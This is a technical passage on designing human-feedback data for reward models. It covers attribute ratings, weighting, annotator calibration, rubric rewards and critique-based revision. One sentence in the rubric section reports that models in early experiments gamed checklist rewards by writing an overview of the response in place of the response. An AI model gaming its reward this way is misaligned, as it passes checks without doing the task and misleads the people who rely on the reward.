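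In the researchers' comparison, rankings took less effort than pairwise choices to reach about the same accuracy. Three rounds of ranking the texts in groups of ten gave a correlation of 0.93 with the true order, and 24 rounds of pairwise choices gave 0.92. The 300 rankings took 1,500 units of effort and the choices took 12,000, assuming that ranking ten texts takes as much effort as five choices. The rankings would still take less effort overall as long as ranking ten texts took less than 40 choices. The judges were simulated, so they could not get tired or lose track of a long list. The section on time and mental effort discusses how long rankings take people in practice.

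### Reward models that read several responses together

An ordinary reward model scores each response without seeing the others, even if the annotator saw them all side by side. Yang and colleagues instead trained a reward model for images and video that reads the prompt and all the responses as one long text and gives each response a score. Its loss is the first step of Plackett-Luce:

loss = −log [e^r(best) / the sum of e^r over all the responses].

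For the autumn-leaves example with the true rewards, the loss is −log(0.437), or 0.83. It uses only the fact that A came first and ignores the order of B, C and D. With two responses, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. About 35% of the 436,000 training records had more than two ranked responses.

The researchers compared this model with one that scored responses separately, using two base models and six benchmarks. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring raised the average from 54.0 to 64.8. With Qwen3-VL-4B, it raised the average only from 63.0 to 65.1, and separate scoring did better on three of the six benchmarks. Joint scoring had its clearest advantage on the two benchmarks that required finding the best of four responses, where it led by 7 to 11 points with both base models. It also took about a quarter of the time to score four responses, because the model processed the image or video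 only once.

The joint model used the best-of-several loss while the other model used Bradley-Terry pairs, so part of the gain may come from the loss and not from reading the responses together. The results also concern images and video, so they may not carry over to text.

When the model scores responses jointly, it reads from left to right, so it scores the first response before seeing the others and the last after seeing them all. The researchers shuffled the responses during training to discourage position bias. Even so, a response's score may change if a better response replaces one of the others, and scores from different groups can't safely be compared. This matters little when a developer only needs to choose among responses to the same prompt, but it rules out using the score as a fixed measure of how good one response is.

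## Rating each response on separate attributes

A developer can have annotators rate each response on several named attributes, using written descriptions of each score so that scores mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. The table condenses the full guidelines given in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

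| Attribute | What the annotator judges | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness to the user | Misses what the user wanted | Fits the request completely |
| Correctness | Accuracy and completeness | Everything is wrong | No errors, nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Clarity and consistency | Incomprehensible | Clear throughout |
| Complexity | Level of language | A child could follow it | An expert could have written it |
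| Verbosity | Length relative to what the prompt calls for | As short as possible | Particularly long or wordy |

Complexity and verbosity scores describe a response without judging its quality, so a high score can be good or bad. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

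Defining attributes well takes work. The project measured agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a difference of four points far more than a difference of one. Kappa was initially 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.17 for coherence, partly because annotators didn't know whether coherence covered the earlier turns of a conversation. After the developers clarified such cases and removed unreliable annotators and outlying scores, kappa rose to 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence. They discarded about half of all annotations in the process.

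*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate each response from 1 to 5 on four attributes: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the response expresses doubt where it should) and helpfulness. Each attribute had its own description of the five scores. For instruction-following, a 3 could mean that the response achieved the user's goal but ignored a restriction such as a required format. GPT-4 also had to write a reason for each score.

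Annotators can see responses one at a time or together. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, annotators rated every response independently. For HelpSteer2, the same annotator rated two responses to a prompt in succession, because early analysis suggested that this made the scores better calibrated. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses at once. A reward model trained partly on these attribute scores predicted human choices slightly better than one trained on GPT-4's overall scores (71.0% against 69.9% on average over four datasets). But GPT-4 had given the overall scores one response at a time, so the gain may have come from seeing the responses together rather than from rating separate attributes.

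### Training a reward model on scores

A regression reward model learns to predict the scores themselves. For HelpSteer2, the developers gave a language model five outputs, one per attribute, and trained it to reduce the squared error:

loss = the sum over attributes of (predicted score − annotators' score)².

If annotators give response D a 0 for correctness and the model predicts 2.5, that attribute adds 6.25 to the loss. Predicting 3.5 for coherence when the annotators gave 4 adds only 0.25. When annotators disagree, the best prediction is their average, so scores of 4, 4 and 1 pull the model towards 3. The loss treats every step on the scale as equal in size, but as explained earlier, annotators may not.

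Predicted scores have a fixed meaning, unlike Bradley-Terry rewards. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that they typically stay between 0 and 4, whereas the rewards from its best Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark. A developer can therefore discard every response with a predicted helpfulness below 3, even if it is the best one for its prompt.

### Who chooses the weights?

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the developer usually multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Which of two responses gets the higher reward can depend on the weights. Suppose B covers exactly what the user wanted to know about autumn leaves but has a confusing sentence, while C is perfectly clear but slightly less useful. The table compares them using two sets of weights that Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer2 reward models of different sizes (the paper prints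 one weight as "0, 3", evidently meaning 0.3).

| | B's score | C's score | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 3 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 2 | −0.40 | −0.33 |

With the 70B weights, B wins by 7.45 to 7.25. With the 340B weights, C wins by 5.98 to 5.82.

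The researchers, not the annotators, chose these weights. They searched for the values that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, so the people who built that benchmark indirectly decided how much clarity counts. Tuning the weights on the benchmark also inflates the models' RewardBench scores. When training assistants, the researchers set the weights for complexity and verbosity to zero. Cui and colleagues averaged their four attributes, which amounts to choosing equal weights.

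Asking people which attributes matter to them may not show how to weight those attributes. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants' survey ratings of each attribute's importance were not highly correlated with how much they later said it had influenced their choices between models. A developer can avoid weights by training on helpfulness alone, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* did in one experiment, but then each annotator decides privately how to balance the other attributes.

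A weighted sum also lets a strength in one attribute make up for a fault in another. With the 70B weights, two extra points for complexity outweigh a lost point for correctness, so more advanced vocabulary can compensate for an error. If some errors are unacceptable, the developer should reject responses below a minimum correctness score before computing the sum.

### What separate scores add

Unlike forced choices, attribute ratings show when every response to a prompt is bad, and they help identify what is wrong with each one. In another example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a response that blames a user's eczema on a tainted body and soul gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because it is well written. Annotators can add detail by ticking checkboxes for incorrect information, important omissions or self-contradiction.

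A developer can change the trade-off between attributes later without new labels. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses the HelpSteer2 ratings to define several targets, then tests how well a model can be steered towards each. SteerLM, a training method that NVIDIA used with both HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, makes the scores part of the prompt. The model learns to write responses with the requested scores, and the developer chooses those scores when using it. The HelpSteer developers requested 4 for both complexity and verbosity. For HelpSteer2, whose responses were about three times as long, they got better results by requesting 2.

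Developers can choose weights only for the attributes that annotators rated. The Open Assistant dataset has scores for creativity and humor, but HelpSteer2 doesn't, so changing the weights on HelpSteer2's five scores can't make a model funnier.

### Do five scores contain five measurements?

An annotator who likes a response may give it high scores for everything. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces back to work by Thorndike in 1920. The published datasets show how closely each attribute follows overall helpfulness (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together):

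| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, the correctness and helpfulness ratings measure almost the same thing. Wang and colleagues suggest that when nearly all responses are coherent, their helpfulness depends on their accuracy. The definitions also overlap, because a response that leaves out something the user asked for loses points on both.

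The halo effect probably contributes too. Each HelpSteer2 score combines ratings from three annotators. Given a kappa of 0.79 between two annotators, the average of three should have a reliability of about 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92. If annotators' errors on helpfulness and correctness were independent, the correlation between the two scores could not exceed about 0.92, even if the two attributes were the same thing. The published correlation is 0.94. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that an annotator who overrates a response's helpfulness also tends to overrate its correctness.

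In the 2023 paper's data, correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525²) of the variance in helpfulness scores. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%, although each contribution is statistically significant. The paper nevertheless cites the 73.0% as evidence that its attributes give a comprehensive account of helpfulness.

A developer can check for the same problem in three ways:

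- Predict one attribute from the others, as above, and see how much each adds.
- Compare different annotators. Suppose two annotators' helpfulness scores correlate at 0.60, their correctness scores also correlate at 0.60, and one annotator's helpfulness scores correlate with the other's correctness scores at 0.57. The estimated correlation without individual errors is 0.57 / √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.95, so the attributes are nearly identical. If the last figure were 0.30, the estimate would be 0.50.
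- Plant a fault. Insert a factual error into a clear response without changing the style, and have different annotators rate the two versions. If coherence falls along with correctness, the scores aren't separate.

Features that aren't among the rated attributes can also affect several scores. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) finds that people perceived longer responses as more factual and as summarizing more viewpoints, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful and creative. These associations were modest, but length was the strongest correlate of perceived factuality. Length may therefore still affect the correctness score even when raters score verbosity separately.

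AI judges may be even worse at separating attributes. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score several attributes of a summary in one output. Its scores for different attributes correlated at 0.979, versus 0.315 for human scores. In a related test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the coherence score depended on which attributes the model had scored before it. Newer judges may do better, but asking about each attribute in a separate request, as Cui and colleagues did, is safer.

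### Coarse scales, ceilings and conversion to pairs

With only five possible scores, many responses get the same one. Wang and colleagues made DPO pairs by choosing the response with the higher helpfulness score and discarding pairs with equal scores. This left 7,221 pairs from about 10,100 training prompts, a loss of 29%. A rater can still prefer one of two responses with equal scores, a problem discussed later in the comparison of ratings with choices.

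Averaging several attributes distinguishes responses more finely than a single score does. The average of four scores from 1 to 5 has 17 possible values. UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt could supply 383,802 pairs, and its reward model trained on 340,025 of them. If equal averages account for the missing pairs, only 11% were ties, though the wide variation in quality among the dataset's 17 source models may also have kept ties low. Cui and colleagues kept some information about how much better one response was by using the difference between the two averages, scaled to at most 1, as a margin in the loss.

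Conversion to pairs discards much of what the ratings recorded, and a developer who changes the weights must build the pairs again and retrain.

A ceiling effect occurs when most responses score at or near the top of the scale. Coherence in HelpSteer2 averages 3.64 out of 4, so if the scores are whole numbers, at least 64% of responses have a 4. A reward model that predicted 3.64 for every response would have an average squared error of 0.42, compared with 1.61 for a model that always predicted the average helpfulness score. The scores no longer separate clear responses from exceptionally clear ones. The lack of variation also lowers kappa and the correlation with helpfulness, so low values don't show that coherence is unimportant. The developer can rewrite the score descriptions to spread out the top scores, or drop the attribute. As models improve, this problem is likely to affect more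 of the general attributes.

### Checklists and rubrics for individual prompts

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced general attributes with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. The AI judge usually answers yes or no to each item. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends that items be objective and cover only one thing each. In its experiments, a language model wrote better checklists overall when it could see candidate responses to the prompt.

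Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics with 7 to 20 items per prompt on medicine and science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers and marked each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One version of the method gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and calculated

reward = total weight of the items satisfied / total weight of all items.

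A short rubric for the autumn-leaves prompt might look like this:

| Item | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the green pigment breaks down (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains where the yellow comes from (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions that some leaves produce red pigment (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids blaming frost (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
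| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

A response earns points for each pitfall it avoids, so an irrelevant reply that never mentions frost would score 0.31 on this rubric, more than D. To prevent this, a developer could give no reward unless the response satisfies the essential items.

In the version that worked best overall, the judge read the rubric and gave the whole response a score from 1 to 10, without adding up items. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. One experiment used about 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and tested the results on 1,000 others:

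| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's score with an AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge's score with an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge's score with a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

In its main experiment, the paper reports a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over a judge with neither a rubric nor a reference answer. The table suggests that much of a gain like this comes from the reference answer, which adds 7.8 points without any rubric. Turning that answer into a rubric adds another 4.2 points. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly beats scoring with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points. HealthBench also scores models with rubrics,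 which may favour models trained on them. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids that problem, the relative gain over plain scoring was at most 7%.

General rubrics, which apply the same items (such as "response is concise") to every prompt, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to general rubrics missing the requirements and common mistakes specific to a prompt. In a separate test, prompt-specific rubrics helped judge models of every size tell approved medical answers from deliberately altered ones, and helped smaller models most.

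*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no items each. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses satisfying every item rose from 21 to 30. Responses also became a third shorter, so the model didn't gain points simply by writing more. But the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

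Models can also learn to satisfy the items without doing the task. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. Yes-or-no items also give no partial credit. *DR Tulu* (2025) has the judge score each item from 0 to 2 and divides the result by 2, so a partly satisfied item can earn half credit.

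Judging every item separately is expensive. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, so a rubric of 7 to 20 items requires 112 to 320 judgements for each prompt. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a statistical model from educational testing to choose which items to judge and to combine the answers. In its standard form, the chance that a response of quality q satisfies an item is

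P(yes) = σ(a(q − b)),

where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. If a is 3, a response one unit above the item's difficulty satisfies it 95% of the time and a response one unit below does so 5% of the time. If a is 0.3, the figures are 57% and 43%, so a yes is weak evidence of quality. A second model predicts both values from the prompt and the wording of the item. Across four datasets, the method scored 1.7 points higher than an ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline.

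This approach assumes that all the items measure a single shared quality. A medical rubric might include an item about warning of a dangerous drug interaction, and answers that do well on the other items might satisfy it about as often as answers that do poorly. The model would then give that item a low discrimination, so the item would hardly affect the reward, however important the warning is to the patient.

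## Making ratings from different annotators comparable

A regression reward model treats every 4 for correctness as the same 4, whoever gave it. Even with written descriptions of the scores, each annotator decides where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. Suppose a strict and a lenient annotator both rate the four autumn-leaves responses:

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
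| Lenient annotator | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Most of the difference is leniency, which shifts every score by about the same amount. Annotators can also differ in spread: one may use the whole scale for responses that another scores only 3 or 4. The quality difference between adjacent scores can also vary along an annotator's scale. Here the strict annotator separates B from C but not A from B, and the lenient one does the opposite. An annotator's standards can also drift during a session, or settle around the first responses they see, so that a mediocre answer looks good after ten bad ones.

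These differences can be large even when everyone rates the same material. In 2022, WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, had annotators score a shared set of about 100 translated sentences from 0 to 100, in the same order. Knowles and Lo (2024) report in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* that one English–Japanese annotator never gave less than 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another used only the five scores from 83 to 87. A third put 98 of 100 scores close to three labelled marks on the slider, in effect using a much coarser scale.

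AI judges can also use a scale differently from people. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a language model used three of the five available labels across fifty judgements, while one person used four and another used all five.

### Subtracting each annotator's average

Suppose A goes to the strict annotator and D to the lenient one. Both get a 3, so the best response ties with the worst. Subtracting each annotator's average (centring) removes the shift. A's score becomes 3 − 2.25 = +0.75 and D's becomes 3 − 4 = −1, so A ranks above D again.

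Standardizing also corrects for spread, by dividing by the standard deviation of the annotator's scores:

z = (score − annotator's average) / annotator's standard deviation.

A then gets +0.78 and D gets −1.22. As Knowles and Lo point out, standardizing leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, so it can't correct unequal steps. If an annotator gives mostly very high and very low scores, the standardized scores will still cluster at the two ends.

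Standardizing can also magnify trivial differences. The annotator who stayed between 83 and 87 had a standard deviation of about 0.78, so a one-point difference, which may be only six pixels on such a slider, becomes 1.3 standard deviations.

### When the correction misleads

Centring worked in the example because both averages came from the same four responses, but annotators usually rate different responses. If the strict annotator rates only A and B, and the lenient one only C and D, their averages are 3 and 3.5. The centred scores are then 0 for A and B, +0.5 for C and −0.5 for D. C gets the highest score because its annotator also happened to rate a bad response.

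Knowles (2021) explains in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* why more computation can't make ratings comparable when two annotators rate different material. One annotator's higher average may come from leniency or from better material, and the scores alone don't show which. In one example, a raw score of 50 standardizes to 0 if the annotator's other scores are 25, 50 and 75, to +0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and to −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100.

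WMT's own rankings had this problem. The organizers began standardizing scores in 2017, when annotators judged separate sentences and nearly every batch contained translations from all the competing systems. In 2019 they introduced batches made of whole documents, which often left some systems out. If standardizing removed only the differences between annotators, deleting one system's scores would not change the order of the others. When Knowles deleted the lowest-ranked system and recalculated, the order changed in 18 of the 25 rankings based on documents and 4 of the 21 based on separate sentences. Deleting the highest-ranked system instead changed 17 of the document rankings and none of the sentence rankings. Many of these changes were swaps between systems of similar quality.

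A preference dataset has the same weakness if one annotator rates mostly medical answers and another mostly casual ones. If the model is worse at medicine, centring each annotator's ratings hides that by giving both sets an average of zero. Randomly assigning answers to annotators, recommended earlier for comparing tie rates, helps here too.

Even with random assignment, small batches differ by chance. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores one annotator gives, and t the standard deviation of leniency across annotators. Centring on n ratings replaces an error of typical size t with one of about s/√n, so it helps only if n is greater than (s/t)². If s is 1 point and t is 0.3 points, an annotator needs to have rated at least 12 responses. The developer can also subtract only part of the gap between an annotator's average and the overall average. The best fraction is roughly

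t² / (t² + s²/n),

which is 0.31 after 5 ratings and 0.90 after 100.

Academic reviewers usually score only a few papers each. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a program chair of the 2012 ICML machine-learning conference, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". They argue that correction methods often fail because there are too few scores to estimate each reviewer's habits.

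### Comparing scores only within one annotator

A safer remedy is to compare an annotator's scores only with that annotator's other scores. A careful annotator won't give the worse response a higher score, however uneven their scale is. The developer has one person rate all the responses to a prompt, then turns the scores into pairs.

In the example, the strict annotator scored A and B above C, and C above D. The lenient annotator scored A above B and C, and both above D. Neither annotator separated all four responses, but combining their pairs gives the full order A, B, C, D without correcting for leniency.

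Like any conversion to pairs, this method discards the absolute scale. It also depends on the annotator applying the same standard to every response to a prompt, so they should rate those responses in a single sitting.

### Shared calibration items

To keep the scores themselves, a developer can have every annotator rate the same calibration items. With A, B, C and D as the calibration items, the lenient annotator averages 1.75 points more than the strict one, so the developer can subtract 1.75 from the lenient annotator's scores on other prompts to put them on the strict annotator's scale.

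Having two annotators rate the same items gives a much more precise estimate of the difference in their leniency, because differences in response quality cancel out. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and each rating adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 20 shared items give as precise an estimate as 100 randomly chosen items per annotator.

Calibration takes a larger share of the work when each annotator scores fewer sentences. At WMT in 2022, the median English–Chinese annotator scored 3,600 sentences beyond the 100 for calibration, so calibration took less than 3% of the work. The median English–Japanese annotator scored 800 beyond the 100, so it took 11%.

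Calibration items should resemble the rest of the work because, as Knowles warns, annotators may use the scale differently when the mix of material changes. Repeating a few items later in the project also reveals drift. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests repeating clear cases, such as responses that are obviously wrong or off topic, to learn how much an attentive annotator's scores normally vary. The paper then counts a difference in scores as inconsistent only if it exceeds the average difference on those cases by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations.

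### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a harder version of this problem, because people who rate their own health or political influence are each rating something different. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves.

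The researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in government. The Mexican respondents reported less say than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated how much say five people described in vignettes had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. The person with the least say couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers compared respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the vignettes, the Mexican respondents ranked above the Chinese.

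For model responses, the vignettes can be reference responses of known quality. Suppose one contains a serious error and the other is nearly perfect. The strict annotator gives them 1 and 3, and the lenient one gives them 3 and 5. The developer recodes every other score by its position relative to the two references:

| Position | New score |
|---|---|
| Below the poor reference | 1 |
| Equal to the poor reference | 2 |
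| Between the two | 3 |
| Equal to the good reference | 4 |
| Above the good reference | 5 |

The strict annotator's 3 for A becomes a 4, and the lenient annotator's 3 for D becomes a 2. This correction doesn't require equal steps or a constant shift, but it is coarse. For example, B gets a 4 from the strict annotator's score and a 3 from the lenient one's. More references would give finer results if the original scale had enough steps to separate them.

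The method depends on two assumptions, which King and colleagues call response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency here means that annotators judge the references by the same standards as other responses, which is plausible if they can't tell which responses are references. Vignette equivalence means that all annotators perceive a reference as having the same quality, apart from random error. This second assumption fails if some annotators lack the knowledge to notice the serious error.

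King and colleagues also asked people to pick the vignette closest to their own situation. This worked less well, partly because people had trouble keeping all the vignettes in mind. A developer should therefore have annotators score each reference separately, without asking which one a response most resembles. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* develops methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes, partly to reduce the cost of surveys.

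### Estimating each annotator's thresholds

A statistical model can estimate the annotators' scales and response quality together. The ordered logit, described earlier for strength grades, also works for ratings. An annotator gives a response with reward r a score of k or more with probability σ(r − t_k), where t_k is that annotator's own threshold for k. If the strict annotator's threshold for a 4 is 2.5 and the lenient one's is 0.5, response A has a 38% chance of getting at least a 4 from the strict annotator and an 82% chance from the lenient one. A 4 from the strict annotator is therefore stronger evidence of quality than a 4 from the lenient one.

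Estimating separate thresholds for each annotator and attribute takes a lot of data. A five-point scale has four thresholds, so 100 annotators who rate five attributes have 2,000 thresholds between them. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a simpler model for clinicians' ratings of possible answers to mental-healthcare questions. It adds one offset and one slope per clinician to a Bradley-Terry model and penalizes extreme values so that a few unusual ratings can't produce a large correction.

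The model also needs different annotators to rate some of the same responses. Otherwise, it can't separate leniency from quality without some other assumption. King and colleagues reduce the overlap needed by predicting thresholds from respondents' measured characteristics, so only a sample of respondents has to rate the vignettes. A reward model can partly make up for missing overlap by relating similar responses rated by different annotators, but this doesn't help if a single annotator rates all the medical answers.

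### What scores show when the scales are unknown

Wang and Shah assume only that each annotator gives better responses higher scores, and ask what a developer can learn from those scores. Many researchers believed that, under this assumption, only each annotator's own ranking was informative. On that view, if two annotators rated one response each, there would be no ranking to use and the developer could only guess which response was better.

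Suppose the developer randomly gives A to one of our two annotators and C to the other. If the lenient annotator gets A, the scores are 5 for A and 2 for C. If the strict annotator gets A, the scores are 3 for A and 4 for C. Choosing the higher score is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss for every possible pair of scales.

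A rule that includes some randomness can. One example is to choose the response with the higher score with probability

½ + ½ × gap / (1 + gap),

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. When the scores are 5 and 2, the rule chooses A 87.5% of the time. When they are 3 and 4, it chooses A only 25% of the time. On average it is right 56% of the time. The rule works because, if one way of assigning the responses gives a misleading order, the opposite assignment gives the correct order with a larger gap.

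Wang and Shah prove that comparing average or median scores can do no better than chance, however many annotators rate each response, if the annotators' scales are bad enough. But a majority vote over many uses of the randomized rule always does better than chance. They extend the result to ranking many items when each annotator scores two of them. If every true order is equally likely, a randomized method that uses the scores beats any method that uses only the annotators' rankings.

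This protection greatly reduces accuracy when annotators already use the scale in the same way. In one simulation with perfectly calibrated scores, the randomized rule was right only slightly more than 60% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. When one annotator added a full point to qualities between 0 and 1, the randomized rule was right about 55% of the time, and choosing the higher score was right 50% of the time.

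Wang and Shah also warn that workers who rush through small online tasks may give scores that don't match their own rankings. A large gap between two annotators' scores is better evidence than a small one, even when their scales are unknown, but it is much weaker evidence than a comparison by one person. A developer without such comparisons can use the rule's probability as a soft label.

### An experiment with ratings and comparisons

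In the aesthetics study mentioned earlier, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the same people rated and compared the same items. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting worked in three panels of five, and each panel judged 50 paintings of one kind (flowers and birds, landscapes, or figures). The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, each expert compared 612 pairs on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 scores and 45,900 comparisons.

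Before rating, the experts studied example paintings for each score, and they could look at these again at any time. Even so, they used the scale in the very different ways described earlier. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, because each panel saw a different set. Agreement within the panels was higher for comparisons:

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five experts' rankings (Kendall's W, from 0 to 1) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
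| Correlation between rankings from two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Kappa for five experts on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

Comparing whole rankings is somewhat unfair to ratings, because for each quality an expert gave a painting one score but saw it in about 24 pairs. The pairs took roughly 108 of the 115 hours of work. The kappa figures are fairer because they set one direct comparison against the result implied by two scores. Comparisons still had better kappa figures in 12 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

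The comparisons may also have been helped by the order of the tasks, because the experts always rated the paintings first and already knew them when they compared them. Each expert also chose painting A in more than half of the pairs (52.8% to 70.0%). If A wasn't better that often, the experts shared a position bias, which would have increased their agreement.

The ratings added a common scale. No expert compared a landscape with a flower painting, so the comparisons couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best flower painting, or whether either deserved a 4. For each kind of painting and each quality, the researchers chose as anchors three to six paintings that had average scores near 2, 3 or 4 and that the experts largely agreed on. The comparisons determined most of the order, and the anchors tied it to the 1-to-5 scale.

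The researchers calculated the final scores with both Davidson's tie model and Elo, a rating system from chess. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without them. This shows that anchors make the scale more stable, but both methods used the same anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct.

Preference data for language models have a similar gap, because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. A small set of carefully rated responses could help a developer decide which prompts have no acceptable answer. The comparisons would still be used to rank the responses to each prompt.

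### Ties and strength grades use private scales too

Comparing two responses cancels out an annotator's leniency, but when ties are allowed, each annotator has their own threshold for calling one, as the uneven tie rates in the painting study suggested. Three strength grades add two more thresholds, one between "slightly better" and "better" and one between "better" and "much better". An annotator who perceives every difference as twice as large as others do will call fewer ties and use the top grade more often, even if they prefer the same responses.

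The remedies for ratings also work for strength grades, with small changes. For example, annotators can grade a shared set of calibration pairs, which makes each person's thresholds easier to estimate. But centring the signed grades doesn't correct for exaggeration, because each annotator's average measures position bias. If left-right order is random, that average should be near zero however freely they use "much better".

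These corrections don't remove inconsistency within one person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 graded comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Choices originally graded "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" pairs to test their models. Estimating how often an annotator uses "slightly better" doesn't make an individual "slightly better" rating reliable.

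If each annotator will judge only a few pairs and there is no budget for shared items, the developer can't estimate these thresholds well. Training on which option the annotator chose is then safer, with the grades used only to compare pairs judged by the same person. If an annotator calls every difference "much better", their grades don't show which differences are larger, but their choices are still usable.

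## Asking for a critique and a revised response

Critique and revision add new text, whereas the formats described so far leave the responses as the model wrote them. Projects divide the work of critiquing and revising between people and models in different ways.

| Variant | What the annotator does with response D | Who revises it |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique | Writes "Frost is not the cause; the green pigment breaks down" | A language model |
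| Direct edit | Replaces the sentence about frost | The annotator |
| Marked passages | Highlights the sentence and ticks "factually wrong" | A language model |

Critiques and revisions provide text to imitate and pairs of a revision and its original. They can also be used to train a critic, a model that writes critiques of new responses.

D and its revision may differ in a single sentence, so the pair isolates the fault in a way that "A over D" cannot.

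*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined comparisons with direct edits by having annotators improve the response they had just preferred. Some prompts therefore have three responses, ranked in the order edited, chosen, rejected. The annotator compared only the chosen and rejected responses, so ranking the edited one first is an assumption, though a fairly safe one when the same person did the choosing and the editing.

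### Short critiques that a model acts on

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired annotators to critique 5,000 model-written summaries of online posts for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). The researchers had written the critiques themselves for an earlier report in 2022. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can write good critiques, which made it possible to use AI judges for this work too.

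Each annotator named the most important shortcoming of a summary. In 77% of cases this was missing content, and in 16% it was a factual error. An OpenAI model then wrote five revisions. To choose among them, the researchers asked the same model whether each revision was an improvement that took the critique into account, and kept the one with the highest probability of a "yes". People compared the results with the original summaries (ties count as half a win):

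| Revision | Preferred to the original | Fixes the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique, one of five at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

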